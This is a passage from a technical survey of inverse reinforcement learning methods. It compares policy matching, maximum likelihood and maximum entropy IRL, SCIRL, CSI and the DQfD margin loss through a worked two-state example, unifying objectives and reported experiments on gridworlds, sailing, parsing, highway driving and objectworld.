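The main test in the 2007 paper used a 10×10 grid with four moves that each succeeded 70% of the time. The reward was a linear combination of five random features, with weights drawn from between −1 and 1. The learner received 10 trajectories of 100 steps from an optimal expert and ran for 100 rounds.

Neu and Szepesvári compared Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm with three versions of their own: ordinary gradients, natural gradients, and RPROP, which adapts its step sizes. They left out the projection method because they had found it less reliable and less efficient with data. The table gives the mean error, with the standard deviation in brackets.

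| Method | Original features | Transformed features | Perturbed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradients | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0 (0) | 0.0163 (0.0165) |
| RPROP | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0110 (0.0076) | 0.0197 (0.0179) |
| Ordinary gradients | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0256 (0.0237) | 0.1377 (0.3428) |
| Max-margin | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0702 (0.0228) | 0.2473 (0.3007) |

Neu and Szepesvári transformed the features by multiplying them by a random matrix, which mixes and rescales them but still allows the learner to express the true reward. They perturbed the features by adding random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum, so the true reward was no longer a linear function of the features.

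The error in the table is J, calculated with the expert's true policy and the optimal policy for the fitted reward. If both policies are deterministic, each state where they differ adds 2n(s), so the max-margin error of 0.2473 means the learner would choose differently from the expert in states where the expert spends about 12% of the time. For natural gradients, the figure is 0.8%.

This measure favours policy matching, which minimises J directly. Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm is designed to match the expert's value, and two policies can have the same value while taking different actions, for example by going up and then right instead of right and then up. However, Neu and Szepesvári scored the max-margin algorithm on the best policy it found in 100 rounds, which gave it an advantage.

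With the original features, the evidence of a difference is weak. The standard deviation for max-margin is three times the mean, which suggests that a few bad runs raised the average. The algorithm also caught up with the others when it had more demonstrations. The results with the transformed features are clearer evidence, and they agree with the scaling argument. Ordinary gradients also did worse with the transformed features, although they eventually reached good solutions in a longer comparison.

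The second test used a sailing problem by Vanderbei. A boat has to cross a small lake in the shortest time by choosing one of eight directions at each waypoint, while the wind changes at random. Six features describe the boat's direction relative to the wind and the delay from changing tack. The true weight is −100,000 for sailing straight into the wind and between −1 and −4 for everything else. Rescaling the weights to length 1 makes all but one nearly vanish, so this problem also severely tests sensitivity to scale.

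On a 4×4 lake, natural gradients reproduced the optimal action in more states than the max-margin algorithm did, on average over five runs. Neu and Szepesvári did not report the sailing times of the learned policies.

### Parsing sentences

The 2009 follow-up tested the method on parsing, where scaling matters less. A parser works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Neu and Szepesvári treated each partly built structure as a state and each use of a grammar rule as an action. Each feature is 0 or 1 and records whether the parser uses a particular rule. The fitted weights are the rules' scores.

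Neu and Szepesvári trained parsers on *Wall Street Journal* sentences of up to 15 words, with 3,392 weights to learn. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases it finds. On the standard test section, policy matching with a penalty on large weights scored 88.6%, against 88.1% for maximum margin planning and 87.7% for maximum entropy.

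Neu and Szepesvári then repeated the comparison on ten different splits of the data. With the better penalty setting for each method, policy matching scored 88.46% and maximum margin planning 88.45%. The three leading methods did not differ significantly. Policy matching therefore has no clear advantage over a margin method when the features have a natural scale and the score is not J. It also took about 10% longer to train.

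The projection method scored 76.8% on the standard test section, below the 84.5% of an ordinary parser. Neu and Szepesvári had removed its final mixing step because a parser should give the same answer for the same sentence.

### Fitting the same model by maximum likelihood

A learner can also fit the Boltzmann model by choosing the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this amounts to maximising

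Σ n(s) πₑ(a|s) log π_w(a|s).

The policy and the derivative of Q* are the same as in policy matching, and only the measure of fit changes.

In the two-state example, maximum likelihood and the squared error both give βc = ln 9 for the expert who goes to s2 90% of the time, but maximum likelihood does not get stuck on plateaus. Its slope in c is β(0.9 − p), while the slope of the squared error has size 4β(0.9 − p)p(1 − p). With β = 1 and rewards of (10, −10), the slopes are 0.9 and 0.00016. If the expert always goes to s2, c still grows without bound with either method unless the learner limits the weights. Ratia and colleagues require non-negative weights that sum to 1, which gives (0, 1).

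They compared maximum likelihood with policy matching and with Syed and Schapire's MWAL. On a grid with a narrow passage between pits, the expert earned 0.996 and all three methods earned more than 0.95. Maximum likelihood did best, with 0.987, because the other two sometimes got stuck in local minima. On a second grid, where the expert followed marked paths, the three methods performed about equally well.

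The differences were much larger on the sailing problem, with 5,120 demonstrated trips and 10 runs per method. Each method computed the derivative of Q* in three ways: repeating the recursion for ψ until it converged, solving for ψ with a matrix inverse, and taking one step of the recursion. The table gives the learned policy's value, and then the share of states in which its action matched the expert's. The expert's value was −11.76.

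| Method | Full recursion | Matrix inverse | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −11.76 / 93.9% | −11.76 / 93.9% | −11.76 / 94.5% |
| Policy matching | −1,630 / 90.9% | −2,035 / 91.1% | −416 / 93.9% |
| MWAL | −15,440 / 83.9% | −395 / 85.4% | −16,814 / 86.3% |

Ratia and colleagues found that a few moves against the wind caused most of the losses. Each such move carries a penalty of 100,000, so about one in 60 trips is enough to explain a value of −1,630. The squared error may penalize these mistakes too lightly, because it can add at most 2n(s) for any state, however small a probability the learner gives the expert's action. Under maximum likelihood, the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

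These results also show that how often a policy agrees with the expert is a weak measure of its quality. With the matrix inverse, MWAL matched fewer of the expert's actions than policy matching did but lost much less value. One version of policy matching agreed with the expert as often as maximum likelihood did, yet its value was 35 times worse.

The sizes of the gaps are less reliable than the ranking. MWAL's value changed from −15,440 to −395 between the full recursion and the matrix inverse, even though these are two ways of solving the same equation if they use the same optimal policy. Ratia and colleagues could not explain the change. They were also testing a method they favoured, which Montesano had helped to develop.

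Maximum likelihood and policy matching both have a limitation called label bias, because they assign probabilities to single actions. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes, one along a direct road and two along another road that later forks. A Boltzmann policy gives each road a probability of 1/2 at the first junction, so the direct route gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. If the driver uses each route a third of the time, the learner wrongly infers that the direct road is worse, by (ln 2)/β. Neu and Szepesvári accept this criticism but point out that many applications, including parsing, need only a good path, not the right mix of paths.

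Maximum entropy IRL avoids the bias in this case by assigning probabilities to whole paths. Gammelli and colleagues (2026) teach that version and fit its weights by maximum likelihood. Chan and colleagues (2021) observed that modern IRL relies more on likelihood and gradient methods than on the inverse optimisation behind the early margin programs.

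## Structured classification (2012): action margins without repeated planning

Policy matching has to plan again whenever the reward weights change, because it compares the expert with an agent that is optimal under the current reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) instead compares the expert's action with the other actions available in the same state, assuming the agent follows the expert's policy from the next step on. The expert's policy doesn't depend on the weights, so changing them requires no new planning. The paper's method, SCIRL, trains a classifier with states as inputs and actions as labels, and the classifier's weights are the reward weights.

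### Action values as a classifier's scores

Let μₑ(s,a) be the feature expectations of an agent that starts in state s, takes action a and then follows the expert's policy πₑ. These are the successor features of πₑ, so with a linear reward w·φ(s), the action value under πₑ is w·μₑ(s,a).

A linear multi-class classifier has the same form. It represents each input-label pair as a vector, scores the pair by taking the dot product of that vector with a weight vector, and predicts the label with the highest score. If the vectors are μₑ(s,a), the scores are action values. If the classifier then predicts the expert's action in every state, its weights define a reward under which no single departure from the expert's policy increases the expected return, which is Ng and Russell's condition for the expert to be optimal.

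The learner proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate μₑ(s,a) for every recorded state and every action available there.
2. Choose a margin function L(s,a), the lead that the expert's action must have over a. Klein and colleagues use 0 for the expert's own action and 1 for all others.
3. Find the weights that minimise (1/N) Σ [max over a of (w·μₑ(sᵢ,a) + L(sᵢ,a)) − w·μₑ(sᵢ,aᵢ)] + (λ/2)‖w‖², where the sum runs over the N recorded pairs of a state sᵢ and an action aᵢ.
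4. Use w·φ(s) as the reward.

Step 3 uses the same hinge loss as maximum margin planning, but the maximum is over the actions in one state instead of all the policies on a map. The learner therefore only has to compare a few numbers to find it, while maximum margin planning has to call a planner. Klein and colleagues minimise the loss by subgradient descent, but any classifier that maximises a linear score would work.

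For the steady expert in the two-state example, the vectors are:

| State | Going to s2 (expert) | Going to s1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| s2 | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

A required margin of 1 means that 0.5(w2 − w1) must be at least 1. The shortest weight vector that satisfies this is (−1, 1), the same answer as in maximum margin planning.

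If the expert alternates, the differences are (−1/3, 1/3) in s1 and (1/3, −1/3) in s2. Unequal weights score the expert's action higher than the other action in one state and lower by the same amount in the other state, so the learner returns (0, 0) and no weights do better than guessing. Klein and colleagues consider a zero reward very unlikely because a classifier with zero weights guesses at random and so has the worst possible error, but that reasoning doesn't rule out a zero reward for this expert.

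### What the learner has to estimate

Given the transition probabilities, the learner can calculate every μₑ(s,a) from the matrix (I − γPₑ)⁻¹ in Ng and Russell's condition, with about as much computation as evaluating a single policy. With a simulator and access to the expert's policy, it can average several simulated trajectories for each action in each recorded state. For 400 states, five actions and ten trajectories per state-action pair, this requires 20,000 trajectories. The learner can also estimate the vectors from recorded transitions, but these must include actions the expert would not take.

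Recordings of the expert alone don't show where other actions lead. For this case Klein and colleagues propose a heuristic, which assumes that a wrong action only delays the expert by one step:

μₑ(s,a) = γμₑ(s,πₑ(s)) for every a other than πₑ(s).

In *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, Klein (2013) compares this to a driving-school car with two sets of controls. If the passenger briefly nudges the wheel, the driver corrects the error and loses little time. Klein warns that the heuristic probably fails in tasks where a small mistake cannot be undone.

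The heuristic also makes the expert's lead over every alternative equal to (1 − γ)w·μₑ(s,πₑ(s)), so the constraints only require the expert's value to be high in every recorded state. If the features describe states alone, the learned reward depends on the order of the states but not on which actions the expert took. In the two-state example, the constraints become ½(w1 + w2) ≥ 1 and w2 ≥ 1, and the shortest solution is the degenerate reward (1, 1).

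A short recording can hide this problem. If the recording has ten steps and ends in s2, the discounted sum for the last step counts s2 only once, so w2 must be at least 2 and the answer is about (0, 2). Large problems are also more favourable. When each state has its own feature, states that never appear in the recordings get a weight of zero and those that do tend to get positive weights, so the reward draws an agent to the states where the expert spends time.

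### The bound on the expert's loss

Klein and colleagues prove a bound for a deterministic expert whose recorded states follow the expert's long-run distribution, meaning the share of time the expert eventually spends in each state. Averaged over that distribution,

V*(s) − Vₑ(s) ≤ C_f/(1−γ) · (ε_Q + ε_c · 2γ‖R‖∞/(1−γ)).

V* is the best possible value under the learned reward, Vₑ is the expert's value under it, and ‖R‖∞ is the largest absolute reward. The classification error ε_c is the share of the expert's time spent in states where the classifier predicts a different action from the expert's. The estimation error ε_Q is the average difference between the largest and smallest errors in a state's estimated action values.

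The proof first considers an agent that departs from the expert's policy for one step. The classifier's action has the highest estimated value, so the best action's true value can exceed that of the classifier's action by at most the spread in the estimation errors. The classifier's action differs from the expert's in a share ε_c of cases, and in each of these its value can exceed that of the expert's action by at most 2γ‖R‖∞/(1−γ). Multiplying by C_f/(1−γ) extends the bound from one departure to any number.

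C_f measures how much more often other policies can visit a state than the expert does. The steady expert eventually stays in s2 and spends none of its long-run time in s1, so C_f is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, although the method finds a good reward. If each move instead had a 10% chance of leading to the other state, the expert would spend 10% of its time in s1, while an agent that tried to be there would spend 90%, and C_f would be 5.

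The bound is loose even in favourable cases. With γ = 0.9, exact estimates and C_f at its minimum of 1, it equals 180·ε_c‖R‖∞. Two policies can differ in value by at most 20‖R‖∞, so the bound is informative only if the classifier errs less than one time in nine.

The theorem concerns the expert's performance under the learned reward. The experiments instead measured how well a trained agent does under the expert's true reward, which is what someone who wants to train an agent needs to know.

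### Tests on the highway and the mountain car

The 2012 test used a simulated three-lane highway. The expert's true reward favoured speed and penalised collisions more heavily than leaving the road. The learner had 729 features, one for each combination of the car's position and speed and the position of the nearest other car. Klein and colleagues chose such uninformative features on purpose, noting that with the features Syed and Schapire had used in a similar simulator, even random positive weights gave acceptable driving.

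SCIRL received between 9 and 400 expert transitions and used the heuristic for untaken actions. Over 50 runs, it matched the performance of Abbeel and Ng's projection method with about 100 transitions, and both came close to the expert. The projection method had the exact model of the environment and ran for 70 rounds, which took roughly 100 times as long as SCIRL with 400 transitions. An ordinary classifier with the same features did worse with 400 transitions than SCIRL did with about ten.

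The comparison between SCIRL and the classifier reflects the value of both planning and the learned reward. The experimenters solved the MDP once to turn SCIRL's reward into a policy, using information about the environment that the classifier did not have.

In the thesis, Klein added the mountain-car task, which Ng and Russell had also used. The expert's recordings included no states where the car is near the goal but moving away from it. The main competitor was relative entropy IRL, which also avoids repeated planning but needs recordings of random behaviour, so it received 1,000 random trajectories of five steps each in addition to the expert's data. The score was the average number of steps to the goal from a random start over 100 runs.

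On the mountain-car task, SCIRL did better with 30 expert transitions than relative entropy IRL or a support vector machine did with any number up to 300. Once the data included at least one complete trajectory, SCIRL was almost as good as the expert. Mountain car is deterministic, which suits estimating μₑ from a single recorded trajectory. On the highway task, relative entropy IRL came much closer to SCIRL.

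### Classification followed by regression

SCIRL needs a linear reward and an estimate of μₑ. Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, dropped both requirements. Their method, CSI, first trains any classifier that gives each action a score q(s,a). It then treats the scores as optimal action values and works backwards to the reward that would produce them. For a recorded transition from s to s′ under action a, that reward is

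r = q(s,a) − γ max over a′ of q(s′,a′).

A regression on these numbers gives a reward for every state and action.

Suppose a classifier in the two-state example scores the expert's action 1 and the other action 0. The best score is then 1 in both states, so the expert's action gets a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the other gets −0.5. This works for the alternating expert too, because the reward can depend on the action, not only the state. That also makes the reward less informative, since the method can produce one like it for any deterministic policy.

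The scores are also partly arbitrary. If we add 2 to both of the steady expert's classifier scores in s2, the predictions stay the same, but the reward becomes −0.5 for either action in s1 and 1.5 for either action in s2. This is SCIRL's reward of (−1, 1) with 0.5 added to both states. The change is an example of potential shaping, and it turns a reward for choosing to go to s2 into a reward for being there.

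When only the expert's transitions are available, CSI needs its own heuristic. In each recorded state, it gives every action the expert didn't take a reward 1 lower than the lowest r found for any of the expert's actions.

Klein also reports a bound for CSI that depends on the errors of the classifier and the regressor, which are easier to control than errors in μₑ. The bound compares the expert's state distribution with that of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, rather than with the worst case over all policies. However, CSI's classifier does not use the dynamics, so its error can be larger than SCIRL's.

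On the mountain car task, CSI clearly beat SCIRL with ten transitions (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹²), but with 30 or more the differences were not significant at the 1% level. On the highway task, CSI was significantly better with 49 or more. Klein describes the overall advantage as slight.

Both methods find a reward without planning, but as Piot, Geist and Pietquin explain in *Learning from Demonstrations*, a learner must then optimise that reward to imitate the expert. Klein began applying the methods to Atari video games and to a robot arm controlled by brain signals but finished neither project, and names optimising the reward as the difficulty in both.

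*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) follows a similar two-step plan for experts who have a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, and also removes the arbitrary part of the scores. It estimates the expert's policy by classification and takes log πₑ(a|s) as a first reward, which already explains the behaviour. The user then fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy, and evaluating that policy yields the only reward that fits both the behaviour and this constraint. For an expert who goes to s2 90% of the time, setting the reward for going to s1 to zero makes the reward for going to s2 ln 9, or about 2.2. This choice of normalisation does not affect comparisons between policies in the same environment, but it matters if the dynamics or the discount factor change.

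### The margin in deep Q-learning

The action margin later became part of ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, a paper published at a conference in 2018, used it to train a neural network Q(s,a) to play Atari games. Piot and Pietquin were among the co-authors. For each demonstrated action a_E, the method (DQfD) adds the loss

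max over a of [Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)] − Q(s,a_E),

where l is 0 for the demonstrated action and 0.8 for all others. This is SCIRL's loss with a neural network in place of w·μₑ(s,a).

The margin has a different purpose here, which is to keep the values of untried actions below that of the demonstrated one. Q-learning updates each action value towards the reward plus the highest value in the next state. Because demonstrations cover few actions, that highest value may belong to an action that nobody has tried and whose value is arbitrary, and the updates then spread this error. The usual Q-learning losses are still necessary because the margin alone does not relate the values of successive states.

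Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 games, using 5,574 to 75,472 human transitions per game. It outscored a similar agent without demonstrations over the first million steps in 41 games, and the other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat the best human demonstration in 14 games. In two games they examined more closely, removing the margin loss lowered the initial scores and slowed learning. Another method, which uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers that output probabilities, also did worse than DQfD in both games.

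A fixed margin can conflict with the true values. In the two-state example with rewards (0, 1), the value of the expert's action is only 0.5 higher, so a margin of 0.8 penalises even the correct action values. The conflict is worse when the demonstrator is wrong, because the loss then favours an inferior action.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) trained its agent with DQfD, including the margin loss. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applied the same loss to 200 episodes from a rule-based driving controller. The learner ignores the margin wherever it estimates that the controller's action is worse than its own, to avoid copying the controller's mistakes.

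Other recent work uses smoother losses. A baseline in *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) combines Q-learning with cross-entropy on the demonstrated actions. *RankQ* (2026) replaces the hinge with log(1 + exp(Q(s,a⁻) − Q(s,a⁺))), where a⁺ is an action from a successful demonstration and a⁻ is either a perturbed copy of a⁺, a random action or another action from the data. This loss has no fixed margin. It keeps falling as Q(s,a⁺) rises further above Q(s,a⁻), but more and more slowly.

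## What the methods share and what each assumes

Every method so far, apart from policy matching, looks for weights under which the expert does well against the best alternative. A single objective covers them all. The learner minimises

Σ ( max over b in Aᵢ of [w·μ_b + L(b)] − w·μₑ,ᵢ ),

subject to a limit on the size of w. The sum runs over the comparisons i, which can be states, maps or one whole task. In each comparison the expert's behaviour has feature expectations μₑ,ᵢ, and the set Aᵢ holds the alternatives. An alternative b has feature expectations μ_b, and L(b) is the lead the expert should have over it.

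### Choices within one objective

The set of alternatives determines how much planning the learner must do. Ng and Russell's first program and SCIRL compare the actions available in one state and assume that the agent follows the expert's policy afterwards, so they need no repeated planning. Abbeel and Ng compare the expert with a list of whole policies and call a planner in every round to extend the list. Maximum margin planning compares each demonstration with every policy on the map, and its planner finds the maximum over those policies directly.

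The alternatives in Syed and Schapire's game are also all the policies. By the minimax theorem, the value of the game equals

min over w of max over π of [w·μ(π) − w·μₑ],

which is the common objective with L = 0. The adversary therefore picks the reward under which the expert comes closest to the best possible policy. LPAL needs no separate planner because its flow constraints already describe every policy.

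The required margin L(b) is zero in the methods of Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng, and Syed and Schapire. It is 1 in SCIRL and in Komanduru and Honorio's program, and it grows with the loss in maximum margin planning and LEARCH. In maximum margin planning and SCIRL, the expert's choice counts as an alternative with L = 0, so no term of the sum can fall below zero. Once the expert has the required lead everywhere, larger weights bring no benefit, and a penalty on ‖w‖² keeps them small. The methods of Ng and Russell and of Abbeel and Ng leave the expert's choice out of the set of alternatives, so they require a fixed bound on w. Syed and Schapire require the weights to sum to 1 because, with L = 0 and every policy in the set, the zero reward would otherwise give the adversary the best possible score.

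The methods also differ in whether they allow the expert to be suboptimal. Chan and colleagues divide inverse optimisation into classical problems, which require the observed decisions to be exactly optimal, and data-driven problems, which penalise how far the decisions are from optimal. Ng and Russell's first program and Komanduru and Honorio's program are classical, while maximum margin planning and SCIRL are data-driven. Chan and colleagues note that different ways of writing the optimality condition are often interchangeable in a classical problem but lead to different loss functions in a data-driven one.

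The alternating expert in the two-state example shows this effect. The weights w1 and w2 must be equal if no action may beat the expert's, or if no policy may. But when violations are penalized rather than forbidden, SCIRL returns (0, 0) and maximum margin planning returns (−0.5, 0.5). SCIRL counts each recorded state once, so gains in s1 and losses in s2 cancel. Maximum margin planning counts a departure as often as the alternative policy would make it. Always going to s1 has twice the loss of always going to s2, so the method prioritizes making s1 less attractive.

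Policy matching minimises the distance between two sets of action probabilities, so it doesn't require the expert to outperform a best alternative. A lecture from McGill University (2024) divides IRL into maximum margin, feature matching, and methods that use the reward to parameterise a class of policies. Policy matching belongs in the last group. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) lists it among the methods that use a probabilistic model of a nearly optimal expert.

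### What each method needs

The table describes the standard version of each method. "Model" means the learner needs the transition probabilities or a simulator to fit the reward or policy.

| Method | Model | Reward | Does feature scale matter? | Expert | Data | MDPs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's first program | Yes | One value per state | No features | Optimal | Full policy | One | Reward |
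| Abbeel and Ng | Yes | Linear | Yes | Any | Trajectories | One | Mixture policy |
| MWAL | Yes | Linear, known signs | Yes | Any, or none | Trajectories | One | Mixture policy |
| LPAL | Yes | Linear, known signs | Yes | Any, or none | Trajectories | One | Single policy |
| Maximum margin planning | Yes | Linear | Yes | Nearly optimal | Paths | Many | Reward |
| LEARCH | Yes | Non-linear | Depends on the regressor | Nearly optimal | Paths | Many | Reward |
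| Policy matching | Yes | Linear | Not without a penalty on w | May be noisy | Trajectories | One | Reward |
| SCIRL | Not with its heuristic | Linear | Yes | Deterministic, nearly optimal | Transitions | One | Reward |

The methods that return a policy can work with any expert because they guarantee only that the policy will do about as well as the expert, or better. A method that returns a reward has to find one that explains the expert's behaviour, and a bad driver's mistakes are hard to explain with any sensible reward. Slack, balanced weights and Boltzmann policies allow such a method to leave some behaviour unexplained.

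Feature scale matters wherever the learner limits the size of w, because a feature measured in smaller units needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the reward, and so takes up less of the limit.

Methods that don't use margins often need a model too. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) classes feature matching, maximum margin planning and maximum entropy IRL as model-based.

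### Answers to the two-state example

| Method | Steady expert | Alternating expert | What sets the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's first program | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | Bound of 1 on each reward |
| Komanduru and Honorio | (0, 1), (−1, 0) or any average of them | No solution | Required lead of 1 |
| Abbeel and Ng, first round | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | Length of 1 |
| Abbeel and Ng's projection method, at the end | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Remaining matching gap |
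| MWAL and LPAL with only "in s2" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Weights sum to 1 |
| Maximum margin planning | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | Loss |
| LEARCH | (−2.41, −0.41) | (−1.62, −0.62) | Loss |
| Policy matching | (−c, c), with c growing without limit | (0, 0) | Amount of noise |
| SCIRL | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | Required lead of 1 |

The direction (−1, 1) is common because only the difference w2 − w1 affects the expert's lead, and the shortest weight vector with a given difference has the form (−c, c). Penalising the length of w gives this form, as does the bound on each reward in Ng and Russell's program. Komanduru and Honorio's program instead minimises the sum of absolute values, which leaves several weight vectors tied. LEARCH keeps the costs positive, but its answers have the same differences, 2 and 1, as those of maximum margin planning.

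Except in policy matching, the scale depends on each method's own conventions and doesn't measure how strongly the expert prefers s2. Policy matching infers the strength of that preference from the frequency of mistakes.

Some of the zeros in the table appear because the projection method's weights become zero once it matches the expert. The others appear because the alternating expert is optimal only if both states are worth the same.

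### An average in place of the best plan

Maximum entropy IRL changes the maximum in the common objective. Suppose that every action has a certain outcome, and write μ_ζ for the feature totals of a path ζ. Without a required margin, the objective of a margin method is

max over ζ of (w·μ_ζ) − w·μₑ.

Maximum entropy IRL instead minimises

log Σ exp(w·μ_ζ) − w·μₑ,

where the sum runs over all paths. The first term is a soft maximum. For two paths that score 3 and 1, it is 3.13, close to the higher score. For two paths that both score 3, it is 3.69, because the soft maximum also rises with the number of good paths.

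The gradient of the hard version is μ_ζ* − μₑ, where ζ* is the best path. The gradient of the soft version is

Σ P(ζ) μ_ζ − μₑ, with P(ζ) proportional to exp(w·μ_ζ).

With scores of 3 and 1, the better path has a probability of 0.88 and the other 0.12. The learner compares the expert with an average over all paths, in which better paths count more, and stops when the average has the same features as the demonstrations. The reward weights at that point also make the demonstrations most probable if the expert chooses paths according to P. Levine and colleagues explain that such an expert acts almost deterministically when the stakes are high and more randomly when the options have similar values.

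A small routing problem shows what this gains with a noisy expert. One path of 10 steps and 20 paths of 12 steps lead to a goal, every step costs c, and the expert takes the short path on 40% of trips. Maximum margin planning, with the same loss for every wrong path, returns c = 0. A higher c helps to explain the 40% of trips on the short path but makes the other 60% harder to explain, and the majority wins. Maximum entropy IRL takes into account that a traveller who chose at random would find the short path only about 5% of the time. It sets

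1/(1 + 20e^(−2c)) = 0.4,

which gives c of about 1.3. The expert is wrong more often than right but still clearly prefers short paths.

The same comparison with random behaviour rules out the zero reward without requiring a margin. In the two-state example, an agent that moves at random has a discounted total of 1/2 in s2, while the alternating expert has 2/3. The soft version gives the weights (−0.69, 0.69). With these weights, its agent goes to s2 with probability 2/3 from either state, and its discounted total in s2 is also 2/3. An agent that planned optimally with the same weights would still go to s2 and stay there, as it would with the weights from maximum margin planning.

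The method takes its name from another way of stating the problem. Many policies can have the same feature expectations as the expert, and the learner picks the most random of them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses this rule, for large populations of interacting agents, and describes the chosen policy as the least biased explanation of the data. The measure of randomness is causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty about the agent's action at each step, given what the agent knows at that point. For the alternating expert, three policies with μ = (4/3, 2/3) compare as follows:

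| Policy | Discounted causal entropy |
|---|---|
| Alternate | 0 |
| Leave s1 half the time, then stay in s2 | 0.92 |
| Go to s2 with probability 2/3 from either state | 1.27 |

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies equally to all three, whereas maximum entropy selects the last. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) justifies maximum entropy with an argument that resembles Syed and Schapire's game. If an adversary can choose the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, the maximum entropy distribution minimises the expected log loss.

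When actions have uncertain outcomes, a sum over whole paths would treat lucky outcomes as if the agent had chosen them. The *Primer* therefore recommends causal entropy in this case, because it uses only information available to the agent at the time. The soft maximum then applies to the actions in each state:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a).

The usual Bellman equation has max Q(s,a) on its right-hand side. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two versions are identical when transitions are deterministic.

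The soft version takes more computation. A margin method can use A*, which searches only part of a map for one good path, whereas the soft version averages over paths and needs values for every state they might reach. The basic soft version also has no loss function, so a designer can't specify that some errors are worse than others.

It also depends on the expert's mistakes being random. Suppose the expert in the routing problem always takes a 12-step path, perhaps to avoid an obstacle that the features don't describe. No positive c makes the short path less likely than chance, so the soft version pushes c below zero and, without a limit, keeps lowering it. Maximum margin planning also pushes c down. Neither method can recover a preference for short paths if the expert always takes the longer one.

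### Tests on a highway and a grid

In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) compared several margin methods with their own, FIRL, on a simulated highway. FIRL builds new features by combining simple ones with logical conditions, such as "fast and near a police car". The demonstrations came from two experts, a "lawful" one that kept its speed down in the right lane and an "outlaw" that slowed down near police cars. The learners also received many features irrelevant to either style.

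The table gives the share of wrongly predicted actions, the distance between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations, and the average speed. Each cell shows the lawful task first and the outlaw task second.

| Method | Wrong actions | Feature distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% / 0% | 0 / 0 | 2.41 / 2.38 |
| FIRL | 22.9% / 24.2% | 0.025 / 0.027 | 2.31 / 2.38 |
| MMPBoost, started with a speed feature | 24.1% / 24.8% | 0.088 / 0.073 | 2.41 / 2.54 |
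| MMPBoost, started with a lane feature | 25.6% / 25.6% | 0.086 / 0.067 | 1.50 / 1.80 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% / 26.7% | 0.113 / 0.090 | 1.07 / 1.06 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% / 27.2% | 0.111 / 0.096 | 1.07 / 1.06 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% / 39.3% | 0.202 / 0.164 | 1.05 / 1.06 |
| Random | 42.7% / 41.4% | 0.220 / 0.184 | 1.05 / 1.05 |

Maximum margin planning was only about four percentage points less accurate than FIRL at predicting actions on the lawful task, but its car drove at less than half the speed. In the videos, Levine and colleagues saw a car trained with MMPBoost drive a short distance and then slow to speed 1, as the car trained with maximum margin planning did.

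Boosting did not help because MMPBoost's classifiers look only at the demonstrated path and the planner's current path, and with so many features, some irrelevant ones will distinguish the two by chance. FIRL considers the whole state space when choosing features. Levine and colleagues also helped MMPBoost by limiting its first round to one relevant feature. With the speed feature, it matched or exceeded the expert's average speed, but the lawful car sometimes sped in the right lane and the outlaw often sped past police cars.

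Abbeel and Ng's method is designed to reduce the feature distance, so it is surprising that it ended up close to random. The accompanying videos show the learned policies on a new stretch of highway. If the scores also come from new roads, the method's guarantee does not apply, because it covers only the MDP in which the learner matched the expert.

The 2011 paper added a test called objectworld, in which coloured objects lie at random on a 32×32 grid. The agent moves in one of four directions or stays, with a 30% chance that an action instead moves it in a random direction. A state has a positive reward if it is within three cells of an object of colour 1 and within two cells of an object of colour 2. If it meets only the first condition, the reward is negative, and everywhere else it is zero. Colour 2 therefore matters only near colour 1, which a weighted sum of separate colour features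 cannot express. With two colours, the learner has 128 yes-or-no features for the distances to objects, and half describe the objects' inner colours, which never affect the reward.

Levine and colleagues compared Abbeel and Ng's projection method, MWAL, maximum margin planning, MMPBoost and LEARCH with FIRL, maximum entropy IRL and their new method, GPIRL. GPIRL uses the maximum entropy model of the expert but represents the reward as a Gaussian process, a flexible function that varies smoothly with the features. The researchers scored each method by how much value, measured under the true reward, an agent lost by planning optimally for the learned reward. They repeated each test on eight random grids and tried each learned reward on four new grids with the objects in different places.

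With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, GPIRL's rewards consistently worked as well as the true one, even as the number of irrelevant colours grew. FIRL and maximum entropy IRL improved with more demonstrations but still did worse than GPIRL. All three consistently did better than the other five methods.

FIRL, also a margin-based method, failed because the demonstrations were noisy and it found an overly complex reward under which the noisy expert would have been optimal. Maximum entropy IRL handled the noise but could not represent the non-linear reward. GPIRL did well because it handled both the noise and the non-linearity.

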